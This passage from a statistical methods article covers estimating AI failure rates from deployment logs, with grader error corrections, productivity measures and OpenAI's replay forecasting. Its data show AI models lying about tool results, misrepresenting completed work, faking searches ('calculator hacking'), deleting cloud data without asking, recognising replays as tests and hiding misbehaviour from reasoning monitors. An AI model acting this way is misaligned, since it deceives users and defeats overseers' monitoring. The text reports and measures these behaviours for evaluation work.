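Suppose the log's grader catches 40 of 60 known failures and wrongly flags 4 of 2,000 conversations that contain no failure. In squared percentage points, the three terms in the numerator are about 0.0016 for the log's sampling error, 0.0030 for the sensitivity and 0.0098 for the false-alarm rate. The corrected rate is 0.90%, with a standard error of 0.18 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from only four false alarms. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%, and that range alone would allow a corrected rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.1%.

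About 2,700 perfectly graded conversations would also give the company a standard error of 0.18 points, so uncertainty about the grader removes most of the benefit of having 50,000 in the log. Collecting five million conversations would only reduce the standard error to 0.17 points. An analyst who only replaced 400 failures with 451 in the beta prior would get the right rate but a standard error of 0.04 points, less than a quarter of the correct one.

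In a commensurate prior, the larger standard error takes the place of s0:

θ ~ N(0.90, 0.18² + tau²)

Tau now only has to cover the differences that remain after the correction. With tau at 0.1 points, A's estimated failure rate is 0.98%, and the difference from B is 0.82 points, or 1.8 standard deviations. The uncorrected log gave 2.2 standard deviations at the same tau. A fully Bayesian analysis would give the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate their own beta distributions, here Beta(41, 21) and Beta(5, 1997), and estimate them together with θ. This would also avoid the normal approximation, which is poor with only four false alarms.

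*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) takes a similar approach to public reports of security incidents. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories, and people checked samples of the labels. The share of a category's labels that were correct, called its precision, ranged from 13% to 93%. Lambros and Wilson modeled each category's precision with a beta distribution, which gave a 90% interval of 3% to 78% for a category with only one checked label. They carried the uncertainty in precision through to the estimated incident rates, and the plausible ranks of some categories spanned ten or more places.

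Precision carries over from one log to another less well than sensitivity or specificity because it depends on how common the failure is. In the running example, the grader's precision is about 75%, but it would be about 97% if failures were ten times as common. A company that measures precision in one log should not use it to correct another.

If the trial's graders can read part of the log, the company doesn't need the correction formula. They could check all 400 flagged conversations and a random 2,000 of the 49,600 unflagged ones. Suppose they confirm 301 of the flags and find 6 failures among the unflagged conversations. Each of those 6 represents 24.8 unflagged conversations, so the estimated failure rate is (301 + 6 × 24.8)/50,000 = 0.90%. The standard error is about 0.13 points, clearly smaller than 0.18. This works only if the graders can still see what they need, which may include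 files that the company never kept.

### An automated grader that missed most faults

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) illustrates how low a grader's sensitivity can be in practice. The study examined an assistant that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. The assistant was a deployed product, but the conversations came from an automated test program that varied the scenario, the language and the type of customer. Each conversation had five to nine user turns. People reviewed the transcripts and tool calls, and Zhang and colleagues compared their findings with the product's automated checks.

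In the first batch, the automated checks caught two of the nine recurring faults that reviewers found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch of 100 conversations, they caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

The zero resulted mostly from how the company had connected the parts. The product used a language model to grade each conversation on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the order confirmation step, but the model had no category for such faults and filed 113 of them under tone of voice. The notes did not affect the final verdict, because a conversation could fail only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator who used the verdicts as failure labels would have recorded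 a failure rate of zero, although the model's notes described many of the faults.

No correction can recover the true rate from a log in which the checks flagged nothing. If p is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. When checks do flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They present this as a rough illustration, since they never measured specificity and their sensitivity of about 20% refers to recurring faults, not single conversations. The test program also produced an unusually large number of scenarios that the checks handled worst.

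Human reviewers also miss failures. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect. So if the company treats the trial's 12 failures as the full number, it will overestimate the log grader's sensitivity whenever the human reviewers and the grader miss the same kinds of failure.

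### When errors differ between systems

Using the same grader for A and B protects the comparison only if the grader makes the same errors on both. In that case

p_B − p_A = (Se + Sp − 1)(θ_B − θ_A)

The false alarms cancel, and the logged difference is too small but has the right sign.

Suppose instead that A and B both fail in 1.2% of conversations, but the grader catches two thirds of A's failures and only half of B's. The logged rates are then 0.8% and 0.6%. B appears better by 0.2 percentage points, which would be about four standard errors with 50,000 conversations from each system. Different false-alarm rates can distort the comparison just as much. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of A's conversations and 0.3% of B's, B's logged rate rises by 0.2 points more than A's.

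Such differences could arise because automated checks catch some kinds of fault better than others. In the ordering assistant, the checks were better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier turns, such as an item in the basket that the customer never ordered. If a newer system makes fewer obvious mistakes but still loses track of long conversations, the grader will miss a larger share of its failures, and the system will look safer than it is. Sensitivity could also differ if one system's transcripts include its reasoning and the other's don't.

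Grader errors can also vary by task. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures on ordinary tasks and 50% on agentic ones. With the task mixes and failure rates from the reweighting example, it would catch 77% of the failures in the log but only 64% of those in the trial. Correcting the log with the sensitivity measured on the trial's conversations would therefore make its estimated failure rate too high. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation sample with the same probabilities as the main sample.

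The measured failure rate also depends on which model does the grading. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 4 points above a single human reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below. If a company changed its grading model halfway through the log, A's measured failure rate could shift even if A's behavior did not. To avoid this, the company can run one grader over the whole log, or label validation samples from A and B separately and correct each system's failure rate using the grader's error rates for that system.

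### Code as a proxy for productivity

The correction needs an outcome that either happened or didn't. Studies of how much AI helps people often measure something easy to record, such as lines of code, instead of the value of the work. The choice of measure greatly affects the result. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers from MIT and Wharton analysed data on more than 100,000 developers and found that agents working alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) by 65% and software releases by only 20%.

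UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Harvard researchers found a similar pattern at more than 700 software companies. After the companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, but how quickly they closed the issues that track completed work showed no statistically significant change. Reviews became slower, and proposed changes took 49% longer to reach the codebase. A prior based on lines of code would have been far too high for a trial whose outcome is finished work.

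Kwa (2026) tries to bridge that gap with an economic model. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard production function implies that research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. That assumes each new line is worth as much as an old one. But in METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Adjusting for this with a central value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate to roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times. He still thinks research output has probably more than doubled, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

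There is no standard outcome measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, found 187 markers of productivity and related outcomes, but a single study typically used five. Studies reported positive effects more often when they relied on people's impressions than when they used objective measures.

### METR's transcript study

METR's analysis of its own transcripts is the closest thing in AI to a productivity estimate from deployment logs that a trial could borrow. The 5,305 Claude Code transcripts came from January 2026, and the outcome was a time savings factor:

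time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR measured the time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o summarise the assistant's actions and keep the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful results. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed tasks, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

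The seven staff had factors ranging from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. METR thinks running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, but the data can't show that it caused the difference in factors.

METR checked GPT-5's time estimates against only 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another person estimated times for 8 from the resulting code and issue descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. GPT-5 gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases, and a consistent error does not average out over thousands of transcripts as random errors mostly would. When METR asked several staff to estimate their own time savings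 over a few days, every answer was below the factor calculated from their transcripts. METR did not separately test how well GPT-5 could tell successful tasks from failed ones.

### Why time saved overstates productivity

Even perfect time estimates would probably overstate productivity gains, because people take on extra tasks with AI. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

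- The old day's work took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%. When the time savings are larger, the measures move further apart. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. METR's general result is

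gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

This holds if people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value from it. If they misjudge the speedups, the order can reverse.

Transcripts contain only the new tasks, so the time savings factor is at the upper end of this range. Tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", can make up a large share of the total. In METR's validation sample, one person would not have done 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. If someone with a time savings factor of 4 had a similar share of these extra tasks, and they were worthless, the factor for the rest would be only about 2.1.

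The factor also leaves out the hours people spend without the agent. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed in meetings for the other half is 2.5 times as productive overall, not 4. METR calls the bound "soft" partly because AI could save even more time outside Claude Code, although it considers this unlikely for the staff in the study. An analyst setting a prior for a trial could use the factor to assign very large gains a low probability, but centring the prior on it would build the overestimate into the result.

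METR listed a comparison with a randomised trial as future work, but searches in late 2026 found no published comparison. Epoch AI has since applied a similar method to 7,524 pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository, but it had no true times to check its estimates against. On the median pull request, the highest estimate from its three model judges was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI notes that METR's validation doesn't carry over, because Epoch AI's judges read code changes, not full transcripts. METR has also investigated how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate as roughly a doubling. But that estimate is of how fast AI capabilities are advancing, which is a different outcome from time saved on a task. A proper test would have to randomly assign comparable tasks to be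 done with or without AI and keep the transcripts. METR's latest attempt at such a trial had selection problems that made METR distrust the results.

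## Replaying logged conversations through the model under test

System A's log contains no conversations with system B, but the company could generate data on B by taking the openings of A's logged conversations, having B write the next reply to each, and grading those replies. Williams and colleagues developed this method at OpenAI and call it deployment simulation.

### The method in five steps

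1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Give each opening to the candidate model, in an environment as close as possible to the real product, and have it write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
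4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grading prompt for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, and nobody may change it after this point.
5. After release, run the same graders over real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Let r(X → Y) be model X's failure rate when it answers conversation openings from model Y's log, and let r(X) be its failure rate in real use. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from GPT-5.2's log, OpenAI measured r(5.4 → 5.2) and later compared it with r(5.4).

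Replay removes two biases of ordinary logs. The grader judges only the candidate's reply, so the old model's final answer doesn't affect the result. Users' choice of system also doesn't affect the comparison, as long as the company replays the same openings through both systems. In the routing example, agentic tasks made up 10% of A's log and 60% of B's, so two identical systems appeared to differ by 1.0 percentage point. If the company replays A's openings through B, 10% of B's tasks are agentic too, and B fails on 0.8% of all the openings, the same rate as A. The company can make this comparison without knowing which tasks are agentic.

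Other biases remain. The openings come from people who were using the old model, and a better model may attract harder tasks. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies in each opening. If the old model misinterpreted a request and the user spent three messages correcting it, the new model has to continue that conversation, even though it might have responded correctly the first time.

The method also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to B or whether a small mistake would grow. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The result is still a rate per reply, so a company whose trial counts whole conversations would have to convert it.

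Tools are another problem, since a web search or file edit may not work in the replay as it did in the product. The graders also make mistakes, and the same graders score both the forecast and the outcome. If they missed a third of all failures in both, the forecast would still look accurate.

### Three hypotheses about GPT-5.4

About 200,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about what a tool had returned. One category, misrepresenting work completion, is nearly the same as the false claims in the running example.

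They preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they filed them publicly before seeing the outcomes:

- Replay predicts GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates do.
- Replay predicts them better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in more than about 0.003% of replies.

To compare the forecasts, they used the average negative log-likelihood. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, this is

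−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower value is better. They measured the outcomes between 7 and 21 days after release.

Williams and colleagues preregistered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found that a programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts and that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the p-values at each stage.

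| Stage | Replay against GPT-5.2's rates | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The wrong figure for fabricated facts accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66. The final result does not support the claim that replay beats the old model's rates. Replay did better than Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues don't treat the 0.047 result as confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

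The third hypothesis held, since the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit, applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release.

### How good the forecasts were

Replay scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but a few categories dominated the average. The table shows five of them.

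| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as replay predicted. Replay predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose. For calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, replay predicted a fall, but the rate rose to about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

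Replay is better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate will go up or down. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 disallowed-content cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and over all 27 cases the scores were 20 (74%) and 16 (59%). Three of the misses by Challenging Prompts among the 13 were ties, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts.

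Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Their published rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the replay forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates, which require no replay.

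### Error from the environment and error from the traffic

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. This gives r(5.4 → 5.4), which has the right model and the right traffic, so any difference from the real rate must come from the replay environment or from sampling error. On a log scale, the total error then splits exactly into two parts:

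log[r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)] = log[r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] + log[r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first term on the right is the environment error, and the second is the traffic error, which comes from using conversation openings from GPT-5.2's users. The two errors can cancel, which would make the forecast correct by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies in the replay and the software behind the product. They have since fixed this difference. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask.

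A company can also cancel part of the environment error by comparing two models' replays of the same conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model family, OpenAI replayed openings from GPT-5.5's log through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and based its forecasts on the difference. For example, it predicted that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

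In the running example, suppose each logged conversation is a single request and reply. The company replays all 50,000 requests through both systems, and the grader flags 350 of A's replies and 525 of B's. A's log contains 400 failures, so its replay count is an eighth too low. If B's count is too low by the same proportion, B's failure rate on these tasks is 0.8% × 525/350 = 1.2%, or 0.4 percentage points above A's. Comparing B's replay with A's log would have given a difference of only 0.25 points.

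The correction fails when the environment affects the two systems differently. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so a replay with an unrealistic browser would distort the results more for whichever model uses the browser more.

### Changes within a single deployment

Forecasting also requires fairly stable rates, but the rates varied considerably even while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates within each deployment with the change from one model to the next. In the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. The change between models was larger only in the categories that varied most.

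Some of this variation may come from OpenAI updating system prompts and making other adjustments while the models were in use. The size of the variation matters more for borrowing than its cause. If a model's rate changes more between December and January than it does when a new model replaces it, an analyst who treats the old model's rate as fixed will set tau too low.

The variation also affects which openings to replay. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2's conversations from the whole period between 11 December and 31 January, and measured GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March. They now think using only the most recent traffic might have worked better. A company that does this will have fewer openings to replay, which makes forecasts for rare harms less precise.

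### Simulated tools

Replay is hardest for agents, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The company can't restore all of these to their earlier state. It also can't run an untested model on live systems, because the model could cause the harm the company is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. They then had a judge model pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is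 about what guessing would produce.

Models can often detect that they are being tested, which is a problem for most controlled tests. Realistic replay also helps with this. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each of six kinds of conventional test. Evaluators who worry that a model behaves better under test conditions therefore have a good reason to prefer replay, at least for chat.

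The evidence for agents is more mixed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra had 53% fewer flagged runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

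Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. So Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the replay. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this check can't detect awareness that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning.

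Grader error could also favour Astra, because the monitor reads the model's reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. If the monitor's detection rate for severe misbehaviour were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, the whole difference could disappear. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning, which makes such a large gap in detection rates less likely.

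### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI tested how well replaying works by comparing replays of about 100,000 WildChat conversations with its own private data.

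For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old.

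*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares predicted and actual rates across five models and 19 categories. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate, or a factor of about 11.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agentic work as in the other categories. The six include misrepresenting work completion, lying about tools and calculator hacking. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, most of which are agentic. A few very large errors may dominate one average but not the other. WildChat would be a poor source for the running example because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

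Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader had no access to it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0 times. For the smaller set of models in Williams and colleagues' analysis, it rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, which was not statistically significant. The loss of accuracy was concentrated in certain categories. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as expected, because the evidence there is that the model had doubts it did not mention.

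### Estimating tau from past forecasts

A company that keeps a record of its past forecasts can base tau on many gaps between sources instead of just one.

For rare events, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the rate. A rate estimated from y events has a relative standard error of about 1/√y, so its logarithm has a variance of about 1/y. A prior with standard deviation tau on the log scale is therefore worth about 1/tau² observed events. If 95% of past forecasts were within a factor F of the actual rate, and the log errors are normal and centred on zero, then

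tau = ln(F) / 1.96, and the prior is worth (1.96 / ln F)² events

The table applies this to the WildChat result and to two narrower ranges. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a published finding.

| 95% of past forecasts within | tau (log scale) | Events | Conversations, at a rate of 0.8% | Conversations, at 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 11 (WildChat) | 1.22 | 0.7 | 80 | 6,700 |
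| A factor of 5 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 190 | 15,000 |
| A factor of 2 | 0.35 | 8 | 1,000 | 80,000 |

(The approximation is crude below a few events, but a more exact calculation would still put the WildChat prior at only about one event.)

These values limit what replay can add, however many conversations the company replays. In the running example, B's arm of the trial has 18 failures, so on the log scale a forecast worth 0.7 events would get about 4% of the weight in the estimate of B's rate, and one worth 8 events would get about 31%. For false claims of completion, a forecast is therefore useful only if past forecasts were usually within a factor of about 2.

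Rare harms are different because a trial of 1,000 conversations would contain an average of only 0.1 cases of a harm that occurs 10 times in 100,000. Even the WildChat prior carries about seven times as much information as that trial. Adding it would improve the estimate considerably, but the combined estimate would be little more than the forecast itself.

Williams and colleagues' 20 replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 allow a more direct estimate. Their root-mean-square log error, calculated from the published rates, is 0.87, so a new forecast of the same kind would be worth about 1.3 events. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecasts does slightly better, with an error of 0.76 and a value of about 1.7 events. Calculator hacking accounts for 61% of the squared error in the replay forecasts. Without it, replay would be worth about 3.2 events and the old rates about 1.9. The value of the prior therefore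 depends heavily on whether the company believes it has fixed the cause of the calculator-hacking error.

(These errors include the sampling error of the forecasts themselves. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking came from only a handful of flagged replies. A company that replays the same number of conversations can use the spread as it stands, without adding s0.)

The forecasts also violate the formula's assumptions that errors are centred on zero and normally distributed. The real rates were on average about 1.5 times the predicted ones, and some errors were far larger than a normal distribution would produce. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, with errors in the tail roughly ten times larger. If the log errors were normal, that median would imply a standard deviation of 0.6, and a 21-fold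 error would occur about once in two million forecasts, but OpenAI had one within 60 forecasts. A robust mixture prior, with a wide component for occasional replay failures, would fit these errors much better than a single normal distribution.

The errors aren't independent either. All 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 relied on the same software and the same few weeks of traffic, so they contain less information about the next release than 20 independent forecasts would. Using only the most relevant category is even riskier. The forecast for misrepresenting work completion was within 9% of the actual rate, but a single error of that size is compatible with any tau from about 0.04 to 2.6, so it isn't enough to justify a very small tau for false claims.

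### When past errors don't carry over

Past errors are a guide to future ones only if the method stays the same, and OpenAI keeps changing it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, April 2026) called the pipeline experimental and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much that it could no longer fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. The new version did better when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, with a reported median environment error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. But environment error is only one part of the total error, and OpenAI has to start a new record of complete forecasts.

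New capabilities can also make the method's past accuracy a less reliable guide. Williams and colleagues tested forecasts only for successive models in one series, and they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If B can use a tool that A never had, the openings in A's log contain few requests for it. An old error rate can also be too optimistic if the new model hides more of its reasoning or recognises replays more often.

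Some harms are too rare to have a useful record. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. An error rate from common misbehaviour, such as harassment, is weak evidence about a catastrophic failure that no one has seen in any log.

An outside evaluator also has to consider which provider's models produced the logs. WildChat's conversations were with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues don't know whether the dataset predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

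Finally, OpenAI compared its forecasts with rates in real use, not with the results of a randomised trial. A trial may have paid participants, harder tasks and stricter graders, so tau has to cover both the gap between replay and real use and the gap between real use and the trial. If the two gaps are independent, their variances add. When each has a 95% range of a factor of 2 in either direction, the combined tau is √(0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.50, and the forecast is worth 4 events instead of 8.

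## What borrowing gains and what it risks

Borrowing from a log makes an estimate less noisy but may bias it. The estimate becomes more accurate overall only if the log's own bias is small enough, and for a single failure rate a simple formula gives the limit.

### The break-even bias

Let s be the standard error of A's failure rate in the trial, s0 its standard error in the log, and b the log's bias, meaning the gap between the two true rates. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. If the company pools the two sources and weights each by the inverse of its variance, the log's weight is w = s²/(s² + s0²). The mean squared errors are

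- trial alone: s²
- pooled: w²b² + s²s0²/(s² + s0²)

The pooled error is smaller exactly when

b² < s² + s0²

So pooling helps only if the bias is smaller than √(s² + s0²), the standard error of the difference between the log and trial estimates. In the running example, this break-even bias is √(0.34² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.35 percentage points. The break-even bias is the same for the difference between B and A, because pooling doesn't change B's error.

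The break-even point falls as the trial gets bigger but barely changes with a longer log. With 10,000 conversations in A's arm, it would be about 0.12 points, so a log that improves the estimate from a small trial can worsen the estimate from a larger one.

The observed gap of 0.4 points is above the limit for pooling, but some of it is chance. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap gives 0.4² − 0.35² ≈ 0.04 as an estimate of b². This suggests a bias of about 0.2 points, which favours pooling, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

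A significance test for conflict doesn't help much either. If the bias were exactly at break-even, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only about 17% of the time. The bias would have to be about 0.97 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and pooling would then make the mean squared error of A's estimated rate almost eight times as large as with the trial alone.

Partial borrowing tolerates more bias. With a commensurate prior, the estimate improves as long as b² < s² + s0² + 2tau², so a tau of 0.2 points raises the break-even bias to about 0.45 points. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), in points, of the estimated difference between B and A, assuming true rates of 1.8% and 1.2%.

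| Bias of the log | No borrowing | tau = 0.2 | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Even a perfect log can reduce the typical error only from 0.54 to 0.42 points, because it contains nothing about B. The possible loss from borrowing is much larger. Full pooling gains almost nothing over tau = 0.2 when the log is perfect, and does clearly worse when it isn't.

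### False conclusions

A release committee may care less about the average error than about how often the analysis leads it to a wrong conclusion. The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

Suppose A and B both have a true failure rate of 1.2% on the trial's tasks, but A's rate in the log is 0.8%. With full pooling, A's estimated rate is about 0.8% whatever happens in the trial, so B appears worse by about 0.4 points on average. The company declares a difference when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.68 points. B will therefore be declared worse if its observed rate is about 0.28 points too high by chance. That is 0.8 standard errors, so it happens about 20% of the time. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 20%, and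 nearly all of the false positives count against B.

*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed-form formula for the false positive rate when only one arm borrows. The false positive rate depends on that arm's unknown true rate and can approach 100%. The next table applies the formula to the example, with the log's rate below A's true rate in the trial. If the log's rate were too high by the same amount, the false positives would favour B instead.

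| Bias of the log | No borrowing | tau = 0.4 | tau = 0.2 | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.2 points | 5% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.4 points | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.8 points | 5% | 10% | 32% | 63% |

If the log is unbiased, borrowing increases power and keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. For a true difference of 0.6 points, power rises from 20% to 25% with tau at 0.2 points, and to 29% with full pooling. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023) calls the region where both error rates improve the "sweet spot", a term from work by Viele and colleagues. In the example, with tau at 0.2 points, the sweet spot covers log rates from about 0.2 points below A's true rate to about 0.1 points above it. If the log rate is higher than that, the trial would detect a worse B less often than it would without the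 log.

Outside the sweet spot, higher power can be misleading. With full pooling and a bias of 0.4 points, the company would detect the true difference of 0.6 points about 65% of the time, more than three times as often as with the trial alone. But pooling would also have a 20% false-positive rate, and a trial-only test with its threshold loosened to match that rate would detect the difference about 61% of the time. For this reason, *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* compares each borrowing method with a test that has the same actual false-positive rate.

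### Whether dynamic borrowing avoids the problem

In simulations, dynamic methods only partly achieve their aim of borrowing from a good log and ignoring a bad one. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) reports that the 2014 work by Viele and colleagues found better power, fewer false positives and a lower mean squared error when the sources agreed, and losses when they did not.

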